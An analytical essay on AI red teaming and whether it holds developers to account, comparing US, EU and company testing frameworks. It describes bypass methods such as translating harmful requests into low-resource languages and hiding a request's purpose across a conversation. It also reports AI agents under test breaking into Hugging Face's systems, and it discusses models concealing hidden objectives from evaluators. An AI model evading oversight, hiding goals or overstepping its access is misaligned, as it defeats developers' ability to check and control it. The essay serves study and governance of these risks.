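# Red teaming as an organisational practice in AI development, and its limits as a way of holding developers to account

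## What red teaming is and what accountability requires

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to learn how it fails before someone else finds out. In AI development the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or a product built on one. The attackers are called the red team. A typical task is to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, disclose private data or insult the user, and to record what worked.

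Companies that build AI systems present red teaming as evidence that they act responsibly, and governments have begun to write it into law. Public discussion tends to overlook the difference between finding a fault in a system and making its developer answer for it. Whether this reliance on red teaming is justified depends on that difference.

Red teaming has no settled definition. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of it as structured probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure, and notes that the meaning keeps changing with the practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) defines it as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. The common core is an authorised, deliberate attempt to make a system fail or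 cause harm, so that the failure can be found and dealt with. This excludes attacks by criminals, and also a bored user's tricking a chatbot and posting the result, because neither is authorised. It also excludes a customer's report of a bad answer found by accident, because the customer was not trying to make the system fail.

### Origins

The idea of red teaming is much older than the name. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) repeat the writer Micah Zenko's claim that it dates to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church established the Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The advocate worked for the Church, which wanted new saints, and his job was to expose weak cases.

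Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the US military called its own people who played the enemy a "red team".

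Some later red teams questioned their own organisation's thinking. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to dispute prevailing assessments after the 1973 war took Israel by surprise, the CIA formed a "Red Cell" after the attacks of September 11, and the US Army taught officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in their own plans. Other red teams tested security by trying to break into systems. The National Security Agency used them in the 1980s to test classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their computer defences.

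AI developers have mostly inherited the break-in tradition, which Majumdar and colleagues regard as a loss. They think a red team should be able to ask, before anyone writes code, whether AI is a sensible answer to the problem, whereas testers who receive a finished model can only ask how it misbehaves. The criticism has force, though it describes what red teaming should be as much as what it has been, since the tiger teams also tested what others had already built.

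Red teaming spread quickly with generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers were attacking large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Earlier red teams tested whether an intruder could get into a network, but a language model can fail even when an ordinary user asks it an ordinary question. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field still pictures a threat as a hostile person trying to break something, and so overlooks harms that need no attacker. They cite a finding that language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English.

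### Benchmarks, penetration tests, audits and moderation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that anyone can run it on two models and compare them. A red team ought to follow up whatever looks weak. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described the job as a search through a space of possible prompts too large for anyone to cover, while two treated it as a matter of detecting categories of bad content that someone had labelled beforehand. (Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so their answers reflect research habits more than company practice.)

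The distinction between red teaming and benchmarking is blurred because teams save their successful attacks and run them again. A stored list of attacks that a team runs unchanged on every new model is effectively a benchmark. Ten of the interviewees reused datasets that other people had made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how people traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of weakness a system had, but now increasingly use it to rank systems by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as having worked.

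A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, to show which weaknesses an intruder could exploit. Much of what AI red teams look for falls outside this definition because it involves no break-in, as when a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice. According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once the testers show a feasible way for an adversary to influence the system and connect the resulting behaviour to a violation of the system's operational objective. An offensive poem alone would not qualify. The paper also calls a penetration test of an AI system incomplete if the testers examine the servers but ignore the ways someone could steer the model.

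Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, would merge AI and cybersecurity red teaming. They define red teaming as imitating a realistic adversary, who would exploit a weak point in either the model or the ordinary software around it. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. No cybersecurity paper described an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper described the preliminary stage in which a cybersecurity team and its client settle the aims and limits of the engagement. Companies may well agree on such terms without publishing them, but outsiders need written terms to compare what a team did with what its client asked it to do.

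Critics of the merger reply that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own methods while the technology changes so quickly. Sinha and colleagues themselves point out one difference that matters a good deal for accountability, which is that cybersecurity red teams worry mainly about harm to the organisation that owns the system. A failing AI system often hurts somebody else, so the owner has less reason of its own to pay to fix it.

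An auditor compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and reports whether it meets them, so an audit can end in a pass. Red teaming has no built-in pass mark. Here too, the two can overlap in practice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who worked on checking models against the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and counted this as red-teaming research.

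Content moderators review existing material and decide whether it may stay up, while a red team provokes bad material in advance. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, spoke to practitioners in China, one of whom compared red teaming to moderation ahead of time. Another worked at a social media company where a model writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored the comments for assigned keywords. Their work was called red teaming, though most people would consider it moderation.

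### The work, step by step

Behind this variety Ren and colleagues found a workflow of four linked steps, though not every organisation followed all of them.

1. The team forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. In companies the ideas came from developers' hints, talks with clients, unusually aggressive users or a manager's checklist.
2. It designs tests, sometimes with a specialist such as a psychologist.
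3. It attacks, and identifies the harms or weaknesses that the attacks bring out.
4. It proposes fixes to the engineers who defend the system, the "blue team". In several organisations the same employees did both jobs.

The red-teaming sequence ends with a proposal, and accountability requires two further steps. Somebody with authority must decide whether to repair the system, restrict it, delay it, or release it as it stands and accept the risk. Somebody must also report the finding and the decision to people who took no part in either.

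Majumdar and colleagues ask for some of what accountability requires. They accept that an organisation need not fix everything its testers find, but they want it to track each issue, rank it by risk, act on it, and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without this process, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". An organisation can still do all of this in private. Participants in a workshop that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held for the UK government in September 2023 distinguished red teaming from governance more sharply. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises their discussion, saying that red teaming is one tool for managing risk and "is not a governance mechanism in itself".

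### Why sociologists call it a social practice

Red teaming is work that particular people do for particular employers, and those people bring their own ideas of what counts as harm. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and draw on sociology, labour studies and psychology, think these factors largely determine the result. An engineer may overlook them by treating red teaming as a measurement that ought to come out the same whoever performs it.

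A red team has to decide what counts as harm before it can look for it. Early red teams had to invent their own lists of harms while designers were still working out what to test. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with the early days of social media, when companies asked their own engineers to judge what should be removed, and one informal rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Some harms seemed obvious to those employees, but they often underestimated what women, ethnic minorities and other stigmatised groups were facing on the same platforms.

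Red teams share datasets that define harm differently, so the same answer could count as a failure under one and pass under another. In the comparison by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one widely used dataset defines harm by what human raters preferred, another by whether an answer breaks the model's own safety constraints, and a third by a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A definition can also be exact and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

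The terms on which testers work also affect the result. Salaried testers have job security, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from speaking publicly about what they find. Outside experts may receive free access to the model or a line on their CV instead of a fee. Volunteers depend on the company's goodwill both for access and for any action on their findings.

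Whether a model gave a working recipe for a poison is a question of chemistry, not taste. But people chose to test for poisons and judged the answer serious, and other people decided what to do about it. Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, not an empirical study, and they say plainly that outsiders know very little about how company red teams work. Some critics go further and suspect "security theater". The essay still establishes that people can be held to account for the choices they make around a test, even though a machine cannot answer for the result.

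### What accountability requires

Nobody can be against accountability, which is part of the trouble with the term. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European Union institutions and wanted a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability was present. He defined it as a relationship between two parties that meets several conditions.

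The **actor** is the person or organisation that has to explain itself. In AI development this would normally be the company, or the executive who approved a release. The actor is hard to identify in a large organisation, which Bovens discusses as "the problem of many hands". A tester finds a flaw, a safety lead grades it, a product manager weighs it against a launch date and a director signs. Each can truthfully say that they did not decide the outcome alone. A forum can get round this by holding the company as a whole to account, or by starting with the person at the top.

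The **forum** is whoever the actor answers to, and it must be a specific person or body. Bovens's examples include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. The general public reading a company's website does not qualify.

The actor must have a **duty to explain** and justify its conduct. The duty can come from law or informal expectation, or the actor can impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A company's own promise can therefore create an accountability relationship if the other conditions hold. The company must explain why it released the model given what it knew, as well as how the model scored.

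The forum must then be able to **question** the actor about what it did and whether its information is adequate, and to pass **judgement**. The actor must also face possible **consequences**, which may be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure.

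Scholars disagree about this last condition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because for him this possibility separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". His stricter position seems better for AI developers, since they already publish a good deal about their own tests. Many issue a system card, a report on a new model's testing, risks and safeguards. Such publication is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it, because no particular body has to scrutinise what the company discloses.

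His notion of consequences is loose. If bad press counts, almost any company that publishes an embarrassing result has faced consequences. The other conditions keep the definition from becoming trivial. A journalist who writes a hostile article has imposed a consequence, but has not necessarily been able to ask questions that the company was obliged to answer.

Responsibility, in the sense that companies claim it, does not require a second party. Bovens notes that "accountability" in its broad, approving use comes close to "a sense of responsibility", a willingness to act openly and fairly, and that languages such as French, German and Dutch do not have separate words for the two. An organisation may be right when it declares itself responsible, but accountability depends on what somebody else can ask and do, so the organisation's own declaration cannot establish it. A developer can be careful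 without answering to anyone, or careless while answering to a strict regulator.

A red team does not make a good forum either, although it asks hard questions and passes judgement, because it usually works for the actor and can seldom impose anything on it. A young tester at a contracting firm told Ren and colleagues that his team of six had attacked a client's generative AI system and produced fabricated reports of weather disasters. At first the leadership thought the material might serve as social media promotion. But when the work exposed a flaw in the system's architecture, the client was furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said.

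This is one man's recollection, and the client might tell it differently. But suppose the client quietly repaired the flaw the following week. The red teaming would have worked, and users would have been safer. The client would still not have been accountable, because it owed no one an explanation. Accountability would have required a body outside the contract with the right to see the finding, ask why the attacks stopped, and penalise the client for a bad answer.

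## From a promise of responsibility to a duty to test

A company that promises to "develop AI responsibly" can keep the promise by hiring fifty testers for three months or by asking two engineers to spend an afternoon with the model, and in either case nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the promise. To turn the promise into a duty to test, someone has to decide what triggers a test, who carries it out, what standard the system must meet, who sees the result, and what happens if the system fails.

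A company can exploit a gap at any of these points. If nothing triggers the test, the company can keep postponing it. If nothing specifies who the testers are, the engineers who built the model can evaluate their own work. Without a standard, no result counts as a failure. Gaps in disclosure and consequences most weaken accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Washington, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that included misuse, risks to society and national security. The promise covered new models more powerful than any then available, and the companies also agreed to publish reports on their safety tests. The commitments made it fairly clear which models required testing, and they called for outside testers. But they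 did not specify how much testing to do or require any action after a bad result, so a company could red-team a model, find it dangerous, report this and still release it without breaking the commitments.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made part of this compulsory. A company whose model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train had to give the federal government the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing" and describe what it had done about them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for the tests. The order explicitly required companies to report tests but only implied that they had to run them. It did not prevent a company from releasing a model that had done badly.

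President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government lost its right to the results before anyone could learn much about how well the arrangement worked.

### Brussels

The European Union put its duty to test into a statute, which is harder to undo. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The European Commission, which supervises the providers through its AI Office, can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

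Article 55 leaves open who does the testing, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, signatories must test their own models. They must also bring in "independent external evaluators" unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for this but has to justify them to the AI Office, so a public authority can at least object that they are too lax.

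A legal standard can also require more than a test can show. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to see whether an independent evaluator with the usual access could check the claims each one requires. They rated Article 55 as partly checkable, if evaluators get deeper access to models. They argue that red teaming can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed one during the test would behave just like a model without one. The ratings are Seth and Sankarapu's own judgements, made in a position paper, but the argument about hidden objectives does not depend on them. It applies to any bill that would require a provider to demonstrate the absence of something.

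### Company rulebooks

The most detailed promises are in documents that companies write for themselves. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model's helping someone to make a biological weapon. Legislators have since built on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. What would count as a violation is still legally unclear. (Seth and Sankarapu write that SB-53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, SB-1047, which the governor had vetoed. The fines suggest that they overstate the loss, though the earlier bill's requirement of a third-party safety determination did disappear.)

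OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

The trigger has worked in public at least once. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. In September it confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given a model that rating, and its own rules then required stronger safeguards. The "cannot rule out" trigger is demanding because the company has to act while it is still unsure.

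The standard is looser, since OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a web forum, praises the 2025 version's improved structure but complains that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Outside evaluators take part "when available and feasible", and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published with this version, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

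OpenAI has been changing these rules. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was on the way. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before certain frontier training runs continue, and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. These release gates come earlier than a test just before launch. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. Because of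 the word "may", an outsider who learned that the group had not reviewed a decision could not tell whether anyone had broken a rule.

Anthropic has given up a stronger promise that it made in its original 2023 policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment when it took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when discussing those recommendations.

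The remaining duties are mostly to analyse and disclose. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The report must cover threat models, test results and safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination". If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board.

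Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automated research. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met. However, the trust can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they leave out confidential information. This is much firmer than "when available and feasible". Anthropic also promises to commission a review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of "substantive outcomes".

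### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models "during training and deployment", have an internal team check that the controls work, engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. Red teaming does not appear by name in these four layers, and an auditor might use it or might only read the company's paperwork.

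The external auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a filter it designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, although they have agreed to meet and develop standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

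The public can at least read the accord. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, was still confidential three months after the order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell how it settles any of the five points.

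### The texts side by side

The table uses "open" where a text leaves a point to the company or does not address it.

| Text | What triggers the test | Who tests | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | A new model more powerful than any then available | The company and outsiders: "internal and external red-teaming" | Open | The public, in the company's own report | Open |
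| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023; rescinded January 2025) | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Open | Federal guidance on "relevant AI red-team testing" | The federal government | The company describes its fixes; no bar on release |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A model "with systemic risk" | Open | "Protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | The AI Office, which can demand the records | A duty to mitigate, with fines or withdrawal possible |
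| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Placing such a model on the market, and later changes in its risk | The company and "independent external evaluators", with two exceptions | State-of-the-art methods; the company's own criteria for acceptable risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The company may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025; under revision) | A model that may reach High or Critical | The company; outsiders "when available and feasible" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Advisory group, leadership and board committee; the public in part | No release without sufficient safeguards; leadership decides what is sufficient |
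| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | The company; outside review compulsory in one narrow case | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions | Open: the chief executive and one officer decide |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Open: "during training and deployment" | An internal team and an outside auditor | Controls "operating as intended" | A committee of the company's board | Issues "are remediated", with no deadline or penalty |

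Companies have been most willing to commit to the conditions that trigger testing, and least willing to commit to the standard a model must meet. Only the European texts give a public authority both a right to the test results and the power to punish. Even under those texts, the company makes the initial decision about how much risk is acceptable.

### How outside verification scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tried to measure how much companies commit to in their frameworks. In December 2025 they scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

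They found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, employees who are supposed to be independent of the teams they check. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Without people in these roles, an outside evaluator who finds something alarming may have nobody to tell except the managers responsible for the launch.

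The criteria also gave companies credit for having a process to discover dangers that nobody had listed beforehand, and Stelling and colleagues had open-ended red teaming in mind. Most companies scored close to zero on this. Their frameworks provide for tests of familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking, so a red team that only did what its framework required would probably not look for anything new.

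A company could have scored 54 per cent overall, and 75 per cent on governance, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. The median governance score was 20 per cent, a wider gap than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can copy governance arrangements from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being invented.

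The scores measure documents, so they will underrate a company that tests carefully but writes little and overrate one that writes well but tests little. They also record only whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. The scoring criteria come from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the scorers. A company that rejects the paper's comparison with nuclear power would reject much of the scoring too. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Still, the conclusion that the frameworks work better as "tools for internal iteration" than as a means of external accountability fits the wording of the OpenAI and Anthropic texts very well.

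### What a vague duty gains and costs

There are legitimate reasons to word testing requirements loosely. Developers keep finding new ways to test, and a company bound to a fixed list can ignore any that the list leaves out. Since the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI has continuously tested whether its models can break out of the sealed environment it trains them in, using teams of its strongest models as the attackers. The old White House promise to red-team "models or systems" is broad enough to cover such tests. The phrase "state of the art" in the AI Act has a similar advantage, because the duty grows as methods improve, without legislators having to amend it.

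A precise rule can also require something that nobody knows how to measure. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a safety margin, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one area its tests were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

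In the same log, Anthropic admits a smaller lapse. It had promised to run its evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late. The delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic says that it led to better tests. But because the promise set a date that could be checked, Anthropic had to explain why it missed it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That change may have been sensible, but it also illustrates the main weakness of a self-imposed duty, which is that the company can rewrite a rule after breaking it.

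A company with a vague standard does not need to rewrite it to justify a release. If safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the company that built them also decides whether they do. Every release will then tend to meet the standard, because by releasing a model, the company has decided that its safeguards are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure their risk against that of their competitors, so the whole industry could become laxer while each company stayed within its policy.

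A developer can still withdraw a precise promise, but others can see that it has done so. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough for people to rely on it and to notice its removal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the removal broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic can reply that its promises had some effect while they lasted. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its account of the change, it says that it put the stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic is judging its own record here, and the other companies may have had their own reasons for adopting those frameworks.

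SB-53 could make the problem worse. If a state fines companies for violating their own frameworks, cautious lawyers will advise them to write frameworks that are hard to violate. The legislature could remedy this by specifying some of the content itself, as the EU has begun to do.

### Making a commitment checkable

Companies can choose to set goals that are specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. But Anthropic built the method, wrote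 the report used to settle whether it had met the goal, and judged whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The policy also describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

The accord's third layer shows what a redraft would involve. Each signatory has agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls are operating as intended. A version that an outsider could check might read:

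> At least 30 days before the company first offers a new flagship model to the public, it will give an outside evaluator access to the model with its planned safeguards running. The evaluator must hold no shares in the company and earn less than a fifth of its income from AI developers. It will spend at least 400 working hours trying to obtain the kinds of help listed in a public annex, and 100 more on harms of its own choosing. If two specialists whom the company does not employ judge that any answer would seriously help an attacker, the company will not release the model until the evaluator has repeated the attack and failed. The evaluator will send its full results to the regulator, and within 30 days of the release it will publish the number of attempts, the number of successes and any departure from these terms.

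The figures are illustrative, and people who run such tests would dispute them all. But an outsider could compare the test date with the release date, look at the evaluator's accounts, and ask the regulator whether the results had arrived. The 100 free hours keep some of the flexibility of the vaguer wording, because nobody has to predict what the evaluator will find.

A company could still get around these terms. It might train its model to refuse everything listed in the annex and little else, or call its next flagship model a minor update so that the duty never applied. If the company ignored the terms, the regulator could do nothing unless a law backed them. A law could set a penalty, but its drafters would still have to decide which harms belong in the annex.

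## Deciding what to test and for whose sake

Testers rarely find harms they were not asked to look for, so whoever writes their brief determines much of what they find. The brief sets the scope, or what the team may attack and for how long. The scope is based on a threat model, a description of who might cause or suffer which harm, by what means and under what conditions.

Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team starts with possible real-world damage and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. To estimate the damage, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model can do far more harm when summarising patient records than when helping someone write a story.

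### The model or the whole product

A developer can test a model on its own, or somebody can test the finished product, which connects the model to filters, databases and other software. One advantage of testing the model is that thousands of products may run on it, and they all benefit when the developer repairs a fault. The developer can also start testing before knowing who its customers will be.

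But it cannot know what those customers will connect to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks that work on a model alone may not work against a product, and that testers who look only at the AI overlook weaknesses in the software around it. In one operation, they examined an application that used generative AI to process video and found a flaw in an outdated video component, which an attacker could have used to reach internal resources. Testing the model would not have exposed this flaw. A business that builds on someone else's model therefore has to test its own product, even if the developer's report on the model is impressive.

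### Hostile users and ordinary ones

Most AI safety research assumes an attacker, and there are good reasons to start with one. An attacker can search for a rare failure and exploit it thousands of times, whereas an ordinary user might meet it once. Security failures are also easier to judge, because a tester either obtained protected data or did not, while reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply was offensive.

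Microsoft's team also poses as users who aren't trying to misuse the system. Its testers have talked to chatbots as someone recently bereaved, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intends self-harm. To look for bias in an image generator, they asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same words. That seems right, if only because the attacker asked for harmful content knowingly.

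Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 concentrated on single prompts and only three worked on longer conversations. One of the three had found that a model may refuse a blunt request for something dangerous but grant it after a conversation in which the user conceals the purpose. People in distress also rarely say everything in one message. Practitioners probably favour single prompts because they are cheaper to run and easier to score, rather than because they believe people talk to chatbots that way.

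### Which harms, and harm to whom

The same interviews show how a definition of harm passes from one project to the next. Reusing another team's dataset of attacks saves time and allows a fair comparison with earlier work, but it also means adopting that team's idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reused data rarely questioned its categories. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but that is a good reason only if the taxonomy is complete. Some interviewees used automatic classifiers to pick out harmful prompts, and so adopted whatever the classifier's makers considered harmful.

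People who reuse existing data still choose what to take from it. One researcher took mostly requests for illegal advice, because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. He may well be right, but the Celebrities affected might have wanted to be consulted. Those who built their own datasets had more freedom and relied on their own judgement. A team testing for social stigmas collected them by asking people and reading papers, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and "to people who live in the US".

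Interviewees who gathered real conversations also differed over when to define the harms. One set 22 categories before testing began, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six kinds of risk. A list made beforehand keeps the test on its subject but may leave out unexpected harms. Sorting afterwards can catch these, but the result depends more on who does the sorting.

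Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noticed that practitioners often left the question of "risk for whom" unanswered. The practitioners tended to imagine a general population, without considering teenagers or older people separately. Because they had not named a population at the start, they rarely asked at the end to whom the results applied. All 22 had computer science backgrounds. None reported working with an expert from another field on red teaming, although one observed that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

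Few of the 22 came from industry, but the researchers began with the people who produced the most downloaded and most cited work, and the practices built into popular datasets are likely to spread. They recommend writing tests for a particular community and place of use, with experts in that area helping to define the harm. This makes models harder to compare, because a test designed for teenagers using one chatbot is little help in ranking ten models.

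### Which languages

Red teams usually test in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a small experiment to see what this misses, using a program to translate 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An openly available model from Meta gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent) across the other five languages. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer.

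The exact figure is uncertain because a second program judged the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The 375 attempts are also the same 75 requests in five translations, so they are weaker evidence than 375 independent requests would be.

Microsoft had a more reassuring result with a model whose post-training, the stage that includes safety training, was only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The two findings are compatible, since models have plenty of text to learn from in all three languages, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open how far the result would hold for languages with less.

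Each extra language requires testers who know it, because translation loses slang, euphemism and religious or political allusions. A company can reasonably leave out a language that almost none of its customers speak, as long as it says so. Gaikwad wants everyone who publishes a benchmark to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent, and red teams could do the same for their tests. Outsiders could then check whether the omissions affect people who use the product.

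### Before or after release

Testing before release can prevent harm, and the company can still reconsider the product. Testing after release shows how the system behaves with real users, who often use it in ways its developers didn't expect. Most developers will want both, since a repair can introduce new faults.

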